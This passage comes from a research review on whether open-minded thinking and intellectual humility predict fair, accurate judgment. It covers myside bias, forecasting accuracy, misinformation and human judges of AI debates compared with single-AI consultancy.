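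Their proposed solution depends on the difference between ordinary beliefs and convictions. They ask readers to imagine a planet exactly like Earth except that its roses are always brown. A visitor would accept this as an ordinary fact about the planet. But if the inhabitants believed that left-handed people were morally inferior, the visitor would argue, because the equal worth of people is a conviction. People are emotionally committed to their convictions and often think of them as part of who they are.

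AOT does predict whether people can set aside ordinary knowledge when they judge an argument's logic. For example, people with high AOT scores are better at noticing that "all living things need water, roses need water, therefore roses are living things" is invalid, even though its conclusion is true. Experiments on myside bias, by contrast, usually ask about abortion, party politics or other subjects on which people have convictions. Many convictions are also hard to test. Stanovich and Toplak contrast the claim that health care is the second-largest item in the US federal budget, which anyone can look up, with the claim that Americans spend too much on health care, which no statistic can settle.

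Baron has similarly suggested that people may accept the standards of good thinking but fail to apply them where they are strongly committed. If so, as Stanovich and Toplak point out, AOT scores are least useful in politics and social policy, where a measure of fairness would help most.

The headline study suggests that convictions matter more than whether a claim can be tested. Each of Hubeny and colleagues' headlines was either true or false, and participants could in principle have checked them, but higher AOT still wasn't associated with less bias. People can apparently resist a checkable fact as much as a moral claim when it helps the party they oppose. This gives little reason to hope that judges with strong political views will be fair just because a question is factual.

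Instructions may also matter. In experiments with arguments like the one about roses, researchers usually tell people to assume the premises are true and judge only whether the conclusion follows. In most experiments on myside bias, they don't tell participants to put their opinions aside. Stanovich and Toplak suggest that participants may not notice any conflict between their opinion and a fair rating, in which case an open-minded person has no reason to make an effort. If they are right, AOT scores might predict fairness better among people who are clearly told to ignore their own views.

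A simpler explanation is that people can accept a standard without following it. Erceg, Vrhovnik and colleagues (2025) criticise existing AOT scales on this ground, and add that people can inflate their scores to make a good impression. Both criticisms are reasonable, but they apply equally to the studies of bank tellers and superstition, where the scales predict well, so they can't explain on their own why the scales fail to predict myside bias in particular.

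### Humility and political myside bias

In *Stepping Outside the Echo Chamber*, Bowes, Costello and colleagues (2022) reported a more encouraging result for intellectual humility. They gave several humility questionnaires and several measures of bias to two community samples, of 498 and 477 people. The table describes five of the tasks, based on accounts by Dolan and by Bowes for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP).

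| What participants judged or chose | What counted as less bias |
|---|---|
| Whether a Democratic and a Republican candidate who had each reversed a position were "flip-flopping" | Similar ratings for both candidates |
| Whether each candidate's accidental false statement in a debate was forgivable | Similar ratings for both candidates |
| How good equally strong arguments for and against a political position were | Similar ratings for both sides |
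| Which of two students should win a $30,000 scholarship: one from their own party or one from the other party with better grades | Choosing the student with better grades |
| Which political articles to read | Choosing more articles that contradicted their views |

People higher in intellectual humility showed less bias across the tasks, political topics and samples. The relation was equally strong on the left and right, and it remained after the researchers controlled for general humility. It also held among people with strong political convictions, so indifference to politics does not fully explain it.

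In samples of about 500, a correlation as weak as 0.09 is statistically significant, so a significant correlation here can still be weak. The tasks also differ in how much they involve evidence. Two of them measure how people treat politicians, and a person who dislikes the other party less will probably be more forgiving of its candidates without being any better at judging arguments. The article-choice task resembles Kahan's headline experiment and has the same limitation.

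The scholarship task could not distinguish people who chose on merit from people who wanted to look generous to opponents. Republicans always saw a Democratic student with better grades than the Republican one, and Democrats always saw the reverse, so both motives would lead participants to pick the student from the other party. To tell the motives apart, the researchers would also have needed pairs in which the student from the participant's own party had better grades.

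The argument ratings are the most relevant to judging a debate. Intellectually humble participants were more likely to recognise that the arguments on each side used similar evidence and similar reasoning. The null results for actively open-minded thinking also include argument ratings, so Bowes and colleagues' choice of tasks about politicians can't be the only reason the results for the two traits differ.

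In the 2017 paper that introduced their short scale, Leary, Diebels and colleagues found that intellectually humble people were less inclined to accuse politicians who changed their minds of flip-flopping, and paid more attention to the strength of persuasive arguments. Montez and Harwood (2025), in *Facilitating and Hindering Accurate Perceptions of Argument Strength*, found in an experiment with 308 people that those high in humility were better at distinguishing strong political arguments from weak ones.

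However, people who notice the quality of arguments can still favor their own side. A person could rate strong arguments two points above weak ones and still give every argument for their own side an extra 1.3 points. In Stanovich and Toplak's account of the early AOT research, AOT was also moderately related to the ability to evaluate arguments, even after adjusting for cognitive ability. So the two traits may be more alike in this respect than the contrast between them suggests.

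Hubeny and colleagues provide a useful check because they measured both traits in the same people with the same bias score. The correlation between humility and myside bias was only −0.09 and not significant, but it became −0.17 and significant after they adjusted for party. They had predicted a negative relation but hadn't planned the adjustment. The relation is about as weak as the one Bowes and Tasimi found between humility and hostility.

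Bowes is cautious about what causes the relation. She told Dolan that humble people might be less biased because they feel less anger toward opponents, care more about accuracy or have more empathy. Her team didn't recruit political extremists, so the study may be least informative about the people who most need to overcome a strong prior view.

### Possible reasons for the conflict

Part of the difference between AOT and humility could come from how people use rating scales. Suppose the supporter of nuclear power becomes more hesitant to give extreme ratings and moves each one halfway toward the midpoint of 4. The ratings of 5.2 and 3.9 become 4.6 and 3.95, and the bias score falls from 1.3 to 0.65, although the supporter's view of the arguments hasn't changed. If humble people avoid extreme answers, they will look less biased on any task scored this way. Participants in the headline study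 could answer only "true" or "false", so this couldn't happen there, and the relation with humility was weak.

General questionnaires may also miss how people behave on a particular topic. In research on hostility, questions about humility on a specific issue have sometimes been better predictors than general ones. But this explanation doesn't fit Bowes and colleagues' results very well, because the items Dolan quotes from their questionnaires predicted bias even though they are about opinions and beliefs in general, as AOT items are.

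Another possible explanation is the wording of the items. People can easily agree with an AOT item that says people should consider opposing evidence, while making an exception for their own convictions. It may be slightly harder for them to agree with a humility item such as "I question my own opinions" if they never do so. Some humility scales also measure respect for opponents, which would help with tasks about opposing candidates. Nobody seems to have tested these explanations against each other, for example by rewriting AOT items in the first person and giving both versions to the same people.

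Bowes and colleagues found less bias among humble people who held their political views with conviction, so convictions can't explain the whole conflict. If a strong commitment overrides good thinking habits, it should override humility too. Either humility reduces bias in such people in a way that actively open-minded thinking doesn't, or the humility scales and the bias tasks both partly reflect some other trait, such as courtesy.

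Researchers also disagree about what counts as myside bias. Stanovich and Toplak use the term only for defending convictions. Baron and Streicher use it for any search or inference that favours a conclusion already strong in a person's mind, including which restaurant to visit or which route to drive. On this broader definition, experiments on politics test AOT only where it is likely to reduce the bias least. AOT could still reduce myside bias in ordinary decisions, but that would help little in choosing judges for politically divisive questions.

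### Bias on one issue and bias on another

Stanovich and Toplak report that people who are very biased on one issue tend not to be especially biased on another, whereas some issues reliably provoke more bias than others. On this view, looking for beliefs that make almost anyone biased is more useful than looking for biased people.

If that is correct, no questionnaire can predict bias on a single issue very well. Suppose a person's bias on an issue combines a general tendency with a part specific to that issue. If the general tendency accounts for 4% of the differences between people, their bias scores on any two issues will correlate at 0.04. A questionnaire that measured the general tendency perfectly would still miss the other 96%, so its correlation with bias on one issue could be no stronger than 0.20, the square root of 0.04.

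| Correlation between bias on two issues | Strongest possible correlation between a general trait and bias on one issue | Strongest possible correlation with average bias over 20 issues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.93 |

The values in the last column are higher because the parts specific to each issue partly cancel out when researchers average over many issues. A trait could therefore predict fairly well how someone will judge 20 unrelated disputes on average, even if it is a poor guide to how they will judge one dispute about nuclear power. Studies that combine several topics also have a better chance of detecting a trait's effect than studies of one or two.

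The evidence that bias varies so much by issue is limited to a few studies, most of which were designed for other purposes. Measurement error also makes people's bias on different issues look less correlated than it is. If each bias score has a reliability of 0.50, a true correlation of 0.20 between two issues will appear as 0.10.

Hubeny and colleagues found evidence that a person's bias is reasonably consistent within party politics. They calculated each person's bias from half of the headlines and used it to predict which false headlines that person would accept in the other half. People who had favoured their party in one half accepted more false headlines that suited their party in the other, and fewer that suited the opposing party.

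This doesn't contradict Stanovich and Toplak, who compare separate domains. Headlines about immigration and taxes may produce similar bias because both involve loyalty to a party. That loyalty might not affect how the same person judges arguments about selling organs or paying for university. A person may be consistently attached to a side rather than have a general habit of thinking badly, and a questionnaire about thinking habits wouldn't measure that attachment.

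Baron and Streicher found consistency across their examples, which offers some support for a general trait. But their participants were judging what other people should do, mostly in situations where the participants themselves had no stake, and someone can hold the same standard for all topics yet apply it unevenly.

### Noticing one-sided thinking in others

People rarely work out an answer alone, and have to decide which speakers to trust. AOT scores are better at predicting these decisions. In *People who endorse actively open-minded thinking (AOT) are sensitive to cues*, Baron and High (2019) tested whether people who accept the standards of AOT also apply them to others.

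In Baron and High's first study, 100 adults read eight pairs of short statements. In one pair, both speakers said that Obamacare, the US health insurance law, had harmed many people and should be repealed. One said there was no good reason to keep it, while the other conceded that it had helped some citizens. Participants who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) gave more credit to speakers who acknowledged the other side, with correlations of 0.36 for trust and 0.37 for fairness. These correlations are fairly strong for such noisy measures. The difference in fairness ratings had a reliability of only 0.46, and Baron and High estimate that the fairness correlation would be about 0.60 with perfect measures.

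The second study, also of 100 adults, tested sensitivity to overconfidence with 14 pairs of speakers, one overconfident and one appropriately cautious. In one pair, a scientist says after some tremors that an earthquake won't happen, and another says it is unlikely. People with higher AOT scores gave more credit to the cautious speakers. The correlation was 0.36 when they rated how far they would rely on the speaker and 0.47 when they rated the statement's credibility.

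The results don't seem to reflect politics alone. In the first study, participants who leaned toward the Democrats had higher AOT scores (a correlation of 0.36) but were not clearly better at using the signs of fair thinking (correlations of 0.03 for trust and 0.10 for fairness).

However, part of the relation follows almost automatically from the overlap between the two measures. The AOT questionnaire measures whether people think they should consider evidence against conclusions they favour, and participants in the first study judged whether a speaker who does so has thought fairly, so consistent people will give similar answers to both. The correlations also average over all the statements, so they don't show whether participants judged a one-sided speaker who agreed with them as harshly as one who didn't. A dishonest speaker can also learn to say "probably" and concede a minor point,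 so people who reward these habits will judge well only when the habits reflect real thought.

### When more bias goes with better judgment

In a conference poster, *Myside Bias Can be a Sign of Good Thinking*, Han, Jayawickreme and Fleeson (2025) challenge the idea that a low bias score is always desirable. In three studies, people high in intellectual humility, actively open-minded thinking and need for cognition showed more myside bias than others but evaluated arguments for their own side more accurately. Han and colleagues conclude that the bias may come from having already thought carefully about an issue in light of one's values.

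More bias and better judgment can occur together because a bias score compares only averages. In the invented example below, two people rate strong and weak arguments for each side.

| | Own side, strong | Own side, weak | Other side, strong | Other side, weak | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Tom | 6.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.3 |

Tom has a higher bias score than Priya, but he is much better at telling his own side's strong arguments from its weak ones. He rates them two points apart, while Priya rates them 0.4 points apart, so he would notice when an ally was arguing badly. Someone who chose between them by bias score alone would pick Priya, who is worse at this.

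The humility result is the opposite of what Bowes and colleagues reported, and the AOT result is similar to the unadjusted correlation of 0.13 in the headline study. It is too early to prefer these results to their published results from nearly 1,000 people, but they are another reason to doubt that these questionnaires reliably identify people with low bias scores.

Han and colleagues' account also depends on how people judge the other side's arguments. They report greater accuracy among people high in these traits only for arguments on a person's own side. For example, Tom, who scores higher on these traits than Priya, may be no better than she is at telling the other side's strong arguments from its weak ones, and may rate both slightly lower than she does. If people high in these traits are no more accurate about opposing arguments, they will still tend to underrate the other side when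 it is right.

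## Tests with known answers: forecasting, calibration and false claims

When a question has a known answer, researchers can measure accuracy directly, which a bias score doesn't do. They don't have to decide how much weight the evidence deserved or whose prior opinion was reasonable. On these tests, people who score high on actively open-minded thinking tend to be somewhat more accurate, and intellectually humble people believe slightly fewer false claims. But most of the questions were ones few participants felt strongly about.

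### The Brier score

Forecasting researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a person gave and what happened. An outcome counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives one of two outcomes a 75% chance. If it happens, the score is:

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

If the other outcome happens, the score is 1.125. Lower scores are better, and they range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for giving the wrong outcome a probability of 100%. Some researchers count only one of the two terms, which halves every score on a two-outcome question.

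The score depends on both knowledge and calibration, as three hypothetical forecasters illustrate. Each answers many yes-or-no questions and always gives the same probability to the answer they favour.

| Forecaster | Stated confidence | How often right | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Luis | 75% | 75% | 0.38 |
| Eva | 95% | 75% | 0.46 |

Nora is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing useful. Luis and Eva are right equally often, but Eva scores worse because she is overconfident. Luis would also score worse if he claimed to be 95% sure, so the score gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe.

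Researchers need to score each person on many questions because a single score is weak evidence of skill. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 10% chance will still get a very poor score of 1.62 the one time in ten that it happens.

### Looking for more information

In *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013) reported three online studies of who makes accurate estimates. They compared AOT with need for cognition, grit (perseverance toward long-term goals) and maximizing (the tendency to look for the best option instead of settling for one that is good enough).

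In the first study, 183 Americans looked at pictures of scattered objects, such as 47 balls in four colours, for four seconds at a time, as often as they liked. They then said which type of object was most common and gave a range that they were 80% sure contained the total number of objects. On average, they looked 5.7 times and picked the right type 72% of the time. Their ranges were much too narrow, containing the true total only 52% of the time.

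AOT scores correlated at about 0.18 with picking the right type and 0.28 with giving a range that contained the total. Need for cognition, grit and maximizing predicted neither. The Cognitive Reflection Test did not either, although it correlated with AOT at 0.30.

Haran and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to test whether open-minded people did better because they looked more often. This method divides a correlation into a part that runs through an intermediate step and a part that doesn't. AOT correlated with the number of looks at about 0.25. Their figures imply that, among people with the same AOT score, an increase of one standard deviation in looking went with an increase of about 0.39 standard deviations in correct choices. The part of the relation that runs through looking is the product of the two:

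0.25 × 0.39 ≈ 0.10

That is more than half of the total of 0.18, and the rest is too small to distinguish from zero. For the ranges, the same calculation gives about 0.06 out of 0.28, so looking more often explains less than a quarter of that relation.

A mediation analysis can't prove that open-mindedness made people look more, or that looking more made them accurate. Participants earned a flat 50 cents, and conscientious ones may have both looked longer and filled in the questionnaire more thoughtfully. In the second study, the researchers controlled the number of looks, randomly assigning 220 people to two, five or eight. Participants picked the right type 61% of the time with two looks, 72% with five and 71% with eight, so more information helped up to a point. But AOT no longer predicted accuracy on either task. A study of this size would miss a correlation of 0.18 about a quarter of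 the time, though it would almost certainly detect one of 0.28.

Like the people in this second study, people who judge an AI debate from the transcript alone can't gather more evidence. On these results, choosing judges with high AOT scores would do little to improve their accuracy. It might help more if judges could question the AI systems or check sources themselves. However, as Haran and colleagues point out, nobody in the second study had an opinion about the objects before seeing them. The study therefore didn't test whether open-minded people give fairer weight to evidence against their existing beliefs, which a judge with strong prior beliefs would have to do.

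Extra information can also mislead. In the third study, 200 people predicted the winners of ten American football games from an unnamed past season, and could ask for up to ten facts about the teams before each prediction. People with higher AOT scores asked for more facts. They also made more correct predictions in the six games that the team with the better record won (a correlation of about 0.21). But they did slightly worse in the other four games, which were upsets where most of the facts favored the wrong team (−0.13, a borderline result).

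Haran and colleagues analysed the four upsets separately from the other six games, but nobody can know in advance which games will be upsets. Judging from their figures, the correlation between actively open-minded thinking and accuracy across all ten games was probably below 0.10. Four upsets in ten games is about normal for the sport, so the week was not unusual. Open-minded people gained little overall because the facts they collected only modestly predicted who would win.

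### AOT in a forecasting tournament

From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran a tournament in which university teams forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project won. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 of its forecasters over the first two years. The 199 questions included whether Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt and whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria on a given date. The forecasters' average Brier score was 0.30, compared with 0.53 for someone who gave every possible answer the same probability.

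Before each season, forecasters took a set of psychological tests, including the AOT scale that Haran and colleagues had used. The researchers also randomly assigned some of them to training in probability and some to teams that shared information. The table shows how each measure was related to accuracy, adjusted for question difficulty. Positive numbers mean that the measure went with better forecasts. The last column gives a model's estimate of each measure's contribution with the others held constant.

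| Measure | Correlation with accuracy | Weight in the combined model |
|---|---|---|
| AOT | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Intelligence | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.49 | 0.35 |

AOT was the weakest of the seven predictors. At a correlation of 0.10, about 53% of the more open-minded half of forecasters would be in the more accurate half, compared with 50% if open-mindedness and accuracy were unrelated. In a simpler analysis that included only AOT, intelligence, knowledge, training and teamwork, AOT made no statistically significant contribution.

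These figures probably understate the relation somewhat. The forecasters were volunteers with university degrees who averaged 5.9 out of 7 on the AOT scale, which left little room for differences between them. The scale was also short, with a reliability of 0.65. But correcting for the unreliability of both measures raises the correlation only to about 0.13. The forecasters were also unusually intelligent, so limited variation should have weakened the correlation for intelligence as well.

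In the first study by Haran and colleagues, AOT predicted accuracy and the Cognitive Reflection Test didn't, but in the tournament the Cognitive Reflection Test correlated with accuracy at 0.15, at least as strongly as AOT. Counting coloured balls mostly takes patience, whereas forecasting Greek debt also takes knowledge and reasoning, so AOT may be the better predictor only on tasks that mostly require persistence.

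The tournament also offers little support for the idea that open-minded people are more accurate because they gather more information. AOT correlated at only 0.05 with both the number of forecasts per question and the time spent before forecasting. These are imperfect measures of research, since someone can read for an hour and leave a forecast unchanged. Still, one might expect AOT to predict how often people revised their forecasts, because it is defined partly by willingness to revise one's opinions.

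People who update a forecast shortly before an event know more than they did at the start, so frequent revision isn't purely a sign of skill. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at first forecasts, the effect of updating on accuracy disappeared. They also found that intelligence mattered less for accuracy as the tournament went on. Scores on a test of visual patterns correlated with accuracy at 0.22 on the first 50 questions but 0.10 on the last 50, perhaps because practice reduced the advantage of the most able forecasters.

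Past accuracy predicted future accuracy much better than any questionnaire did. Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, and the two groups' accuracy differed by more than half a standard deviation on average over the rest of the two years. In a later analysis of the same tournament, accuracy in one season correlated at 0.70 with accuracy in the next. The accuracy measure in that analysis also depended on how many questions people answered, so part of the correlation may reflect steady participation. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied two seasons of a later tournament. They report that, among the traits measured before forecasting began, intelligence consistently predicted accuracy.

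### Forecasters' written explanations

Written explanations let researchers check how people reasoned, not just which standards they endorse. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4o to score 55,463 explanations that Good Judgment forecasters had written for their forecasts. The model rated each explanation from 0 to 2 on 60 qualities, including active open-mindedness, which the researchers defined as being willing to seek out and reflect on contrary evidence, and open to changing one's mind because of it.

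The researchers combined the ratings into a single score, using a statistical method that weights the qualities that help predict accuracy and drops the rest. The score correlated with accuracy at 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 for forecasters' averages over a season. Averages are easier to predict because much of the luck in individual outcomes cancels out.

Open-mindedness contributed almost nothing to either score. It received no weight for single forecasts. The table compares its weight for forecasters' averages with the weights of some other qualities.

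| Quality of the explanations | Weight in predicting a forecaster's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The stated probability matches the reasoning | 0.046 |
| Attention to how much time is left | 0.032 |
| Agreement with a point made by a teammate | 0.025 |
| Active open-mindedness | 0.003 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.017 |
| Vague generalities instead of facts | −0.019 |
| Oversimplification | −0.036 |

For single forecasts, extreme confidence was the strongest warning sign, followed by confirmation bias.

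Open-mindedness may still be useful despite its near-zero weight, because the method tends to drop a quality that overlaps with others. Confirmation bias, which is nearly the opposite of open-mindedness, did receive weight. In an ordinary regression that kept all the qualities, open-mindedness had a weight of 0.019, about the same size as confirmation bias but well below the best predictors. The explanations were also short, with a median of 35 words, which left forecasters little room to discuss contrary evidence. Closed-minded reasoning may be easier to detect in a short text than open-minded reasoning.

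The combined score was more useful for identifying poor forecasters than for picking out the best. Accuracy rose steeply within the lowest third of scores and much less above that.

In one comparison, people did worse than the model at this task. Other forecasters had rated the usefulness of 5,190 of the explanations, and their ratings correlated with accuracy at only 0.07, compared with 0.23 for the model-based score. The ratings correlated at 0.62 with the length of the explanation, which had almost no relation to accuracy. In a separate study with different questions, however, human ratings did slightly better than the model-based score for single forecasts, at 0.19 against 0.16. People can therefore recognise good reasoning to some extent, but even experienced forecasters can mistake length for quality.

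### Humility and belief in false claims

Research on intellectual humility has paid more attention to false claims than to forecasts. In *Intellectual humility and misinformation receptivity*, Bowes and Fazio (2024) combined results from 27 papers with 33,814 participants. They analysed beliefs, intentions and behaviour separately. A positive correlation for intentions or behaviour means more intellectually humble people were more inclined to avoid misinformation or follow the evidence.

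| Outcome | Average correlation with humility | Range expected in 90% of similar new studies |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in false claims, all types | −0.15 | −0.41 to 0.11 |
| Belief in conspiracy theories | −0.11 | −0.36 to 0.13 |
| Belief in pseudoscience | −0.20 | −0.48 to 0.08 |
| Belief in fake news | −0.12 | −0.29 to 0.06 |
| Intentions, all types | 0.13 | −0.07 to 0.33 |
| Behaviour, all types | 0.30 | 0.03 to 0.57 |

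Intellectually humble people believe fewer false claims on average, but the relation is weak and varies a lot between studies. The ranges for its expected size all include zero, so we should expect some studies to find no relation or even the reverse.

The stronger result for behaviour is weaker evidence about judgment than it seems, because 47 of its 60 correlations concerned self-reported precautions against COVID-19, such as social distancing. Someone might keep their distance out of concern for others, without being any better at evaluating claims about the virus. Among intentions, humility correlated at 0.29 with intending to investigate dubious claims, but at only 0.06 with being unwilling to share fake news.

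The relation between intellectual humility and belief in false claims also depends on which part of humility researchers measure. On the Comprehensive Intellectual Humility Scale, the relation was strongest for items about overconfidence (−0.21 to −0.28) and weakest for items about respect for other people's viewpoints (−0.04 to −0.08).

Part of that difference could come from people who tend to agree with every statement, including false claims. They score as arrogant on the reverse-scored overconfidence items but humble on the respect items, which would make the first correlation look stronger and the second weaker.

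### Telling true from false and doubting everything

A person who doubts every claim will believe few false ones, but will also reject many true ones. To separate good judgment from general doubt, researchers need to include true claims and measure discernment, which is how well people tell the two apart. Signal detection theory, which Hubeny and colleagues used to measure bias in judging headlines, gives a formula for it:

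discernment = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

| Reader | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 80% | 40% | 1.1 |
| Omar | 60% | 20% | 1.1 |
| Ines | 80% | 20% | 1.7 |

Omar believes half as many false claims as Lena only because he is harder to convince. He is no better than she is at telling true claims from false ones, but Ines is. The difference matters for a debate judge, who has to choose between two opposing answers and gets no help from doubting both equally.

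Prike, Holloway and Ecker (2024), in *Intellectual humility is associated with greater misinformation discernment and metacognitive insight*, tested whether humble people are better at telling true headlines from false ones, or might just be more cautious and call more headlines of both kinds false. Humility was associated with better discernment but not with a general tendency to doubt. Bowes and Fazio also cite a 2024 study by Bowes, Ringwood and Tasimi in which humble people were better at distinguishing real topics from invented ones and less likely to mistake meaningless sentences for profound ones. These results are more useful than a low score for belief in false claims, because general doubt can't explain them.

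It is less clear whether humble people know when they are right. Prike and colleagues found that humble people had more metacognitive insight, meaning that their confidence better predicted whether their answers were correct. That fits poorly with earlier findings by Costello and colleagues and by Bowes, so a high humility score is still a weak reason to trust a person's stated confidence.

### From uncontested questions to charged ones

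Most of the evidence that AOT improves accuracy comes from questions that don't threaten people's convictions, such as the number of balls on a screen or, for most Americans, Greece's credit rating. Karvetski and colleagues included political preference among their 60 qualities, but GPT-4o found signs of it in fewer than 1% of explanations, so they left it out of the analysis. Good Judgment forecasters also received regular Brier scores and competed for places on a leaderboard, which gave them reasons to put accuracy before loyalty. A person judging a debate on gun control might have stronger feelings and get no feedback.

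Some of the humility research covers political claims. Bowes and Fazio found similar correlations, between −0.10 and −0.14, for fake news that suited Democrats, suited Republicans or was about neutral subjects. This is mildly encouraging, but the averages combine supporters of both parties, so they don't show whether humble partisans resist false stories that suit their own side or mostly reject stories they didn't want to believe. For fake news about COVID-19, the correlation was almost zero, but that estimate is based on only four results.

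The pattern may differ again among people already committed to a false belief. Gollwitzer (2024), in *Intellectual humility as a tool to combat false beliefs*, studied participants strongly committed to anti-vaccination beliefs or political conspiracy theories. According to Bowes and Fazio, those with higher humility scores believed in conspiracy theories more. They suggest that the sample may have contained too little variation in belief, since nearly everyone in it was a believer, but that would normally push a correlation toward zero, not reverse it. Another possibility is that committed believers see their distrust of official accounts as humility. One paper can't settle this, but a fairness test would matter most for people like these.

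People with high AOT scores are more accurate on neutral questions, but this advantage may not carry over to politically charged ones. In the headline study by Hubeny and colleagues, people with high scores favoured their own party about as much as everyone else did.

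## Studies of people who argue with AI or judge AI debates

Unlike people in the headline study, who had to assess each claim on their own, the judge of an AI debate gets help from two AI systems that each try to expose the other's mistakes. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this procedure in 2018 for supervising AI systems that have more knowledge than their human supervisors. They hoped that a false case would be harder to defend than a true one, because a capable opponent can point out its flaws. A judge could then choose the right answer without knowing enough to work it out.

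Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that pointing out a flaw achieves nothing unless the judge can recognize it as a flaw. Judges with strong opinions may notice flaws more readily in one side's case than in the other's.

### Judges with opposing views on COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose 68 judges from a survey of 650 Americans. Half had mainstream views on COVID-19 and half had sceptical ones. They counted people as sceptical if they thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

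The judges assessed factual claims, such as whether hydroxychloroquine consistently helps patients hospitalized with the disease. They first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. In a debate, they then read three rounds of arguments between two copies of the language model GPT-4o, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false, and answered again. Rahman and colleagues compared this with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, which may be wrong. The AI systems could quote both reliable sources and misinformation, and the judges saw only the arguments.

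Judges were right 63.2% of the time before a debate and 70.1% afterwards. In consultancy, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The final version of the paper adds claims about climate change and reports that debate's advantage over consultancy was 4 to 10 percentage points across the two subjects.

On the COVID-19 claims, judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptical ones. The smaller gain for sceptics doesn't necessarily mean that debate works poorly for them, because the gain also depends on how well each group did in consultancy. The odds that a mainstream judge was right were 0.70 times the odds for a sceptical judge in consultancy, and 1.10 times in debate. Combined with the overall results, these ratios imply roughly the following accuracy.

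| Judges | After consultancy | After debate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | about 56% | about 71% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | about 64% | about 69% | 4.7 points |
| All | 60.0% | 70.1% | 10.1 points |

Sceptical and mainstream judges were about equally accurate after a debate, but debate improved on consultancy by less for the sceptical judges because they had done better than the mainstream judges in consultancy. Perhaps mainstream judges were more willing to believe a lone AI advisor that cited its sources. The difference could also be due to chance, since neither the gap between the groups in consultancy nor the interaction between belief and procedure was statistically significant.

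Debate also improved calibration. Rahman and colleagues seem to use the one-term version of the Brier score, in which always answering 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored slightly worse than that before a debate (0.272) and better after it (0.231). In consultancy, their score worsened from 0.266 to 0.335, and many of the most confident judges were wrong.

The comparison between debate and consultancy has a serious weakness. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first. Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges had more practice and were probably more careful, so some of debate's advantage may come from who was judging. Judges were similarly accurate at the start of the two procedures, which is partly reassuring, but careful people might still gain more from hearing both sides.

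An AOT questionnaire is meant to identify much the same kind of person. But the 17 judges who were not selected never saw a debate, so the study can't show whether choosing thoughtful judges helped.

The claims may also have tested the influence of prior beliefs only weakly. Rahman and colleagues tried to pick claims on which people's existing views would affect their first answers, but some claims, such as that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure, have no obvious mainstream or sceptical side.

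The study's statistical models of accuracy include prior belief, experience with AI chatbots, and either politics or whether the judge lived in an urban, suburban or rural area. The recruitment survey asked about demographics, social and political views and COVID-19, but didn't measure actively open-minded thinking, intellectual humility or science curiosity. Prior belief made little difference to accuracy after a debate, so the remaining differences between judges must have come from something else, possibly knowledge, luck or thinking style. With at most 68 judges, the study could have detected only a large effect of any trait.

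### Judges of less familiar claims

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger study with 507 people across five procedures. Each person judged only one claim, so judges could not improve with practice. The claims concerned ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the judges began with a mistaken general belief about their subject. Many of them probably didn't care much about it, so these prior beliefs were seldom convictions.

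Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but didn't improve after consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%). The rise after debate is statistically significant, but accuracy started below chance. The percentages imply that 92 people judged these debates, and 92 people guessing at random would score at least 57.6% about 9% of the time. The result shows that debate led more judges to correct a mistake than to make one, but it is weaker evidence that judges ended up knowing the answer.

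Carro and colleagues also asked judges how confident they were. The accuracy of judges who were less confident before the debate improved by about 4 to 5 points more than that of the others, but the difference was not significant. This comparison is close to a test of topic-specific humility, although the less confident judges may simply have had more to learn.

Confidence after the debate was more informative. Of everyone who had read a debate on the claim they were judging, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those who then rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A single question about confidence therefore helped to identify reliable judgments without a questionnaire about general habits of thought. It might work less well on political questions, where people can be very confident out of loyalty.

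Like Rahman and colleagues, Carro and colleagues analysed their human judges mainly by prior belief and confidence, not by thinking style. Liu and colleagues asked their 369 judges about education and debating experience, but their list of measures includes none of the three traits. The evidence about AOT comes from studies of people who argued with an AI system themselves.

### Open-mindedness and conspiracy beliefs

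Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories in *Just the Facts*. In these experiments, Americans describe a conspiracy theory they find convincing, explain why, and rate their confidence that it is true from 0 to 100. They then discuss it with a language model that argues against it, and rate their confidence again. In one of the new experiments, belief fell by an average of 14.6 points after such a conversation and by 1.4 points after a conversation about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs.

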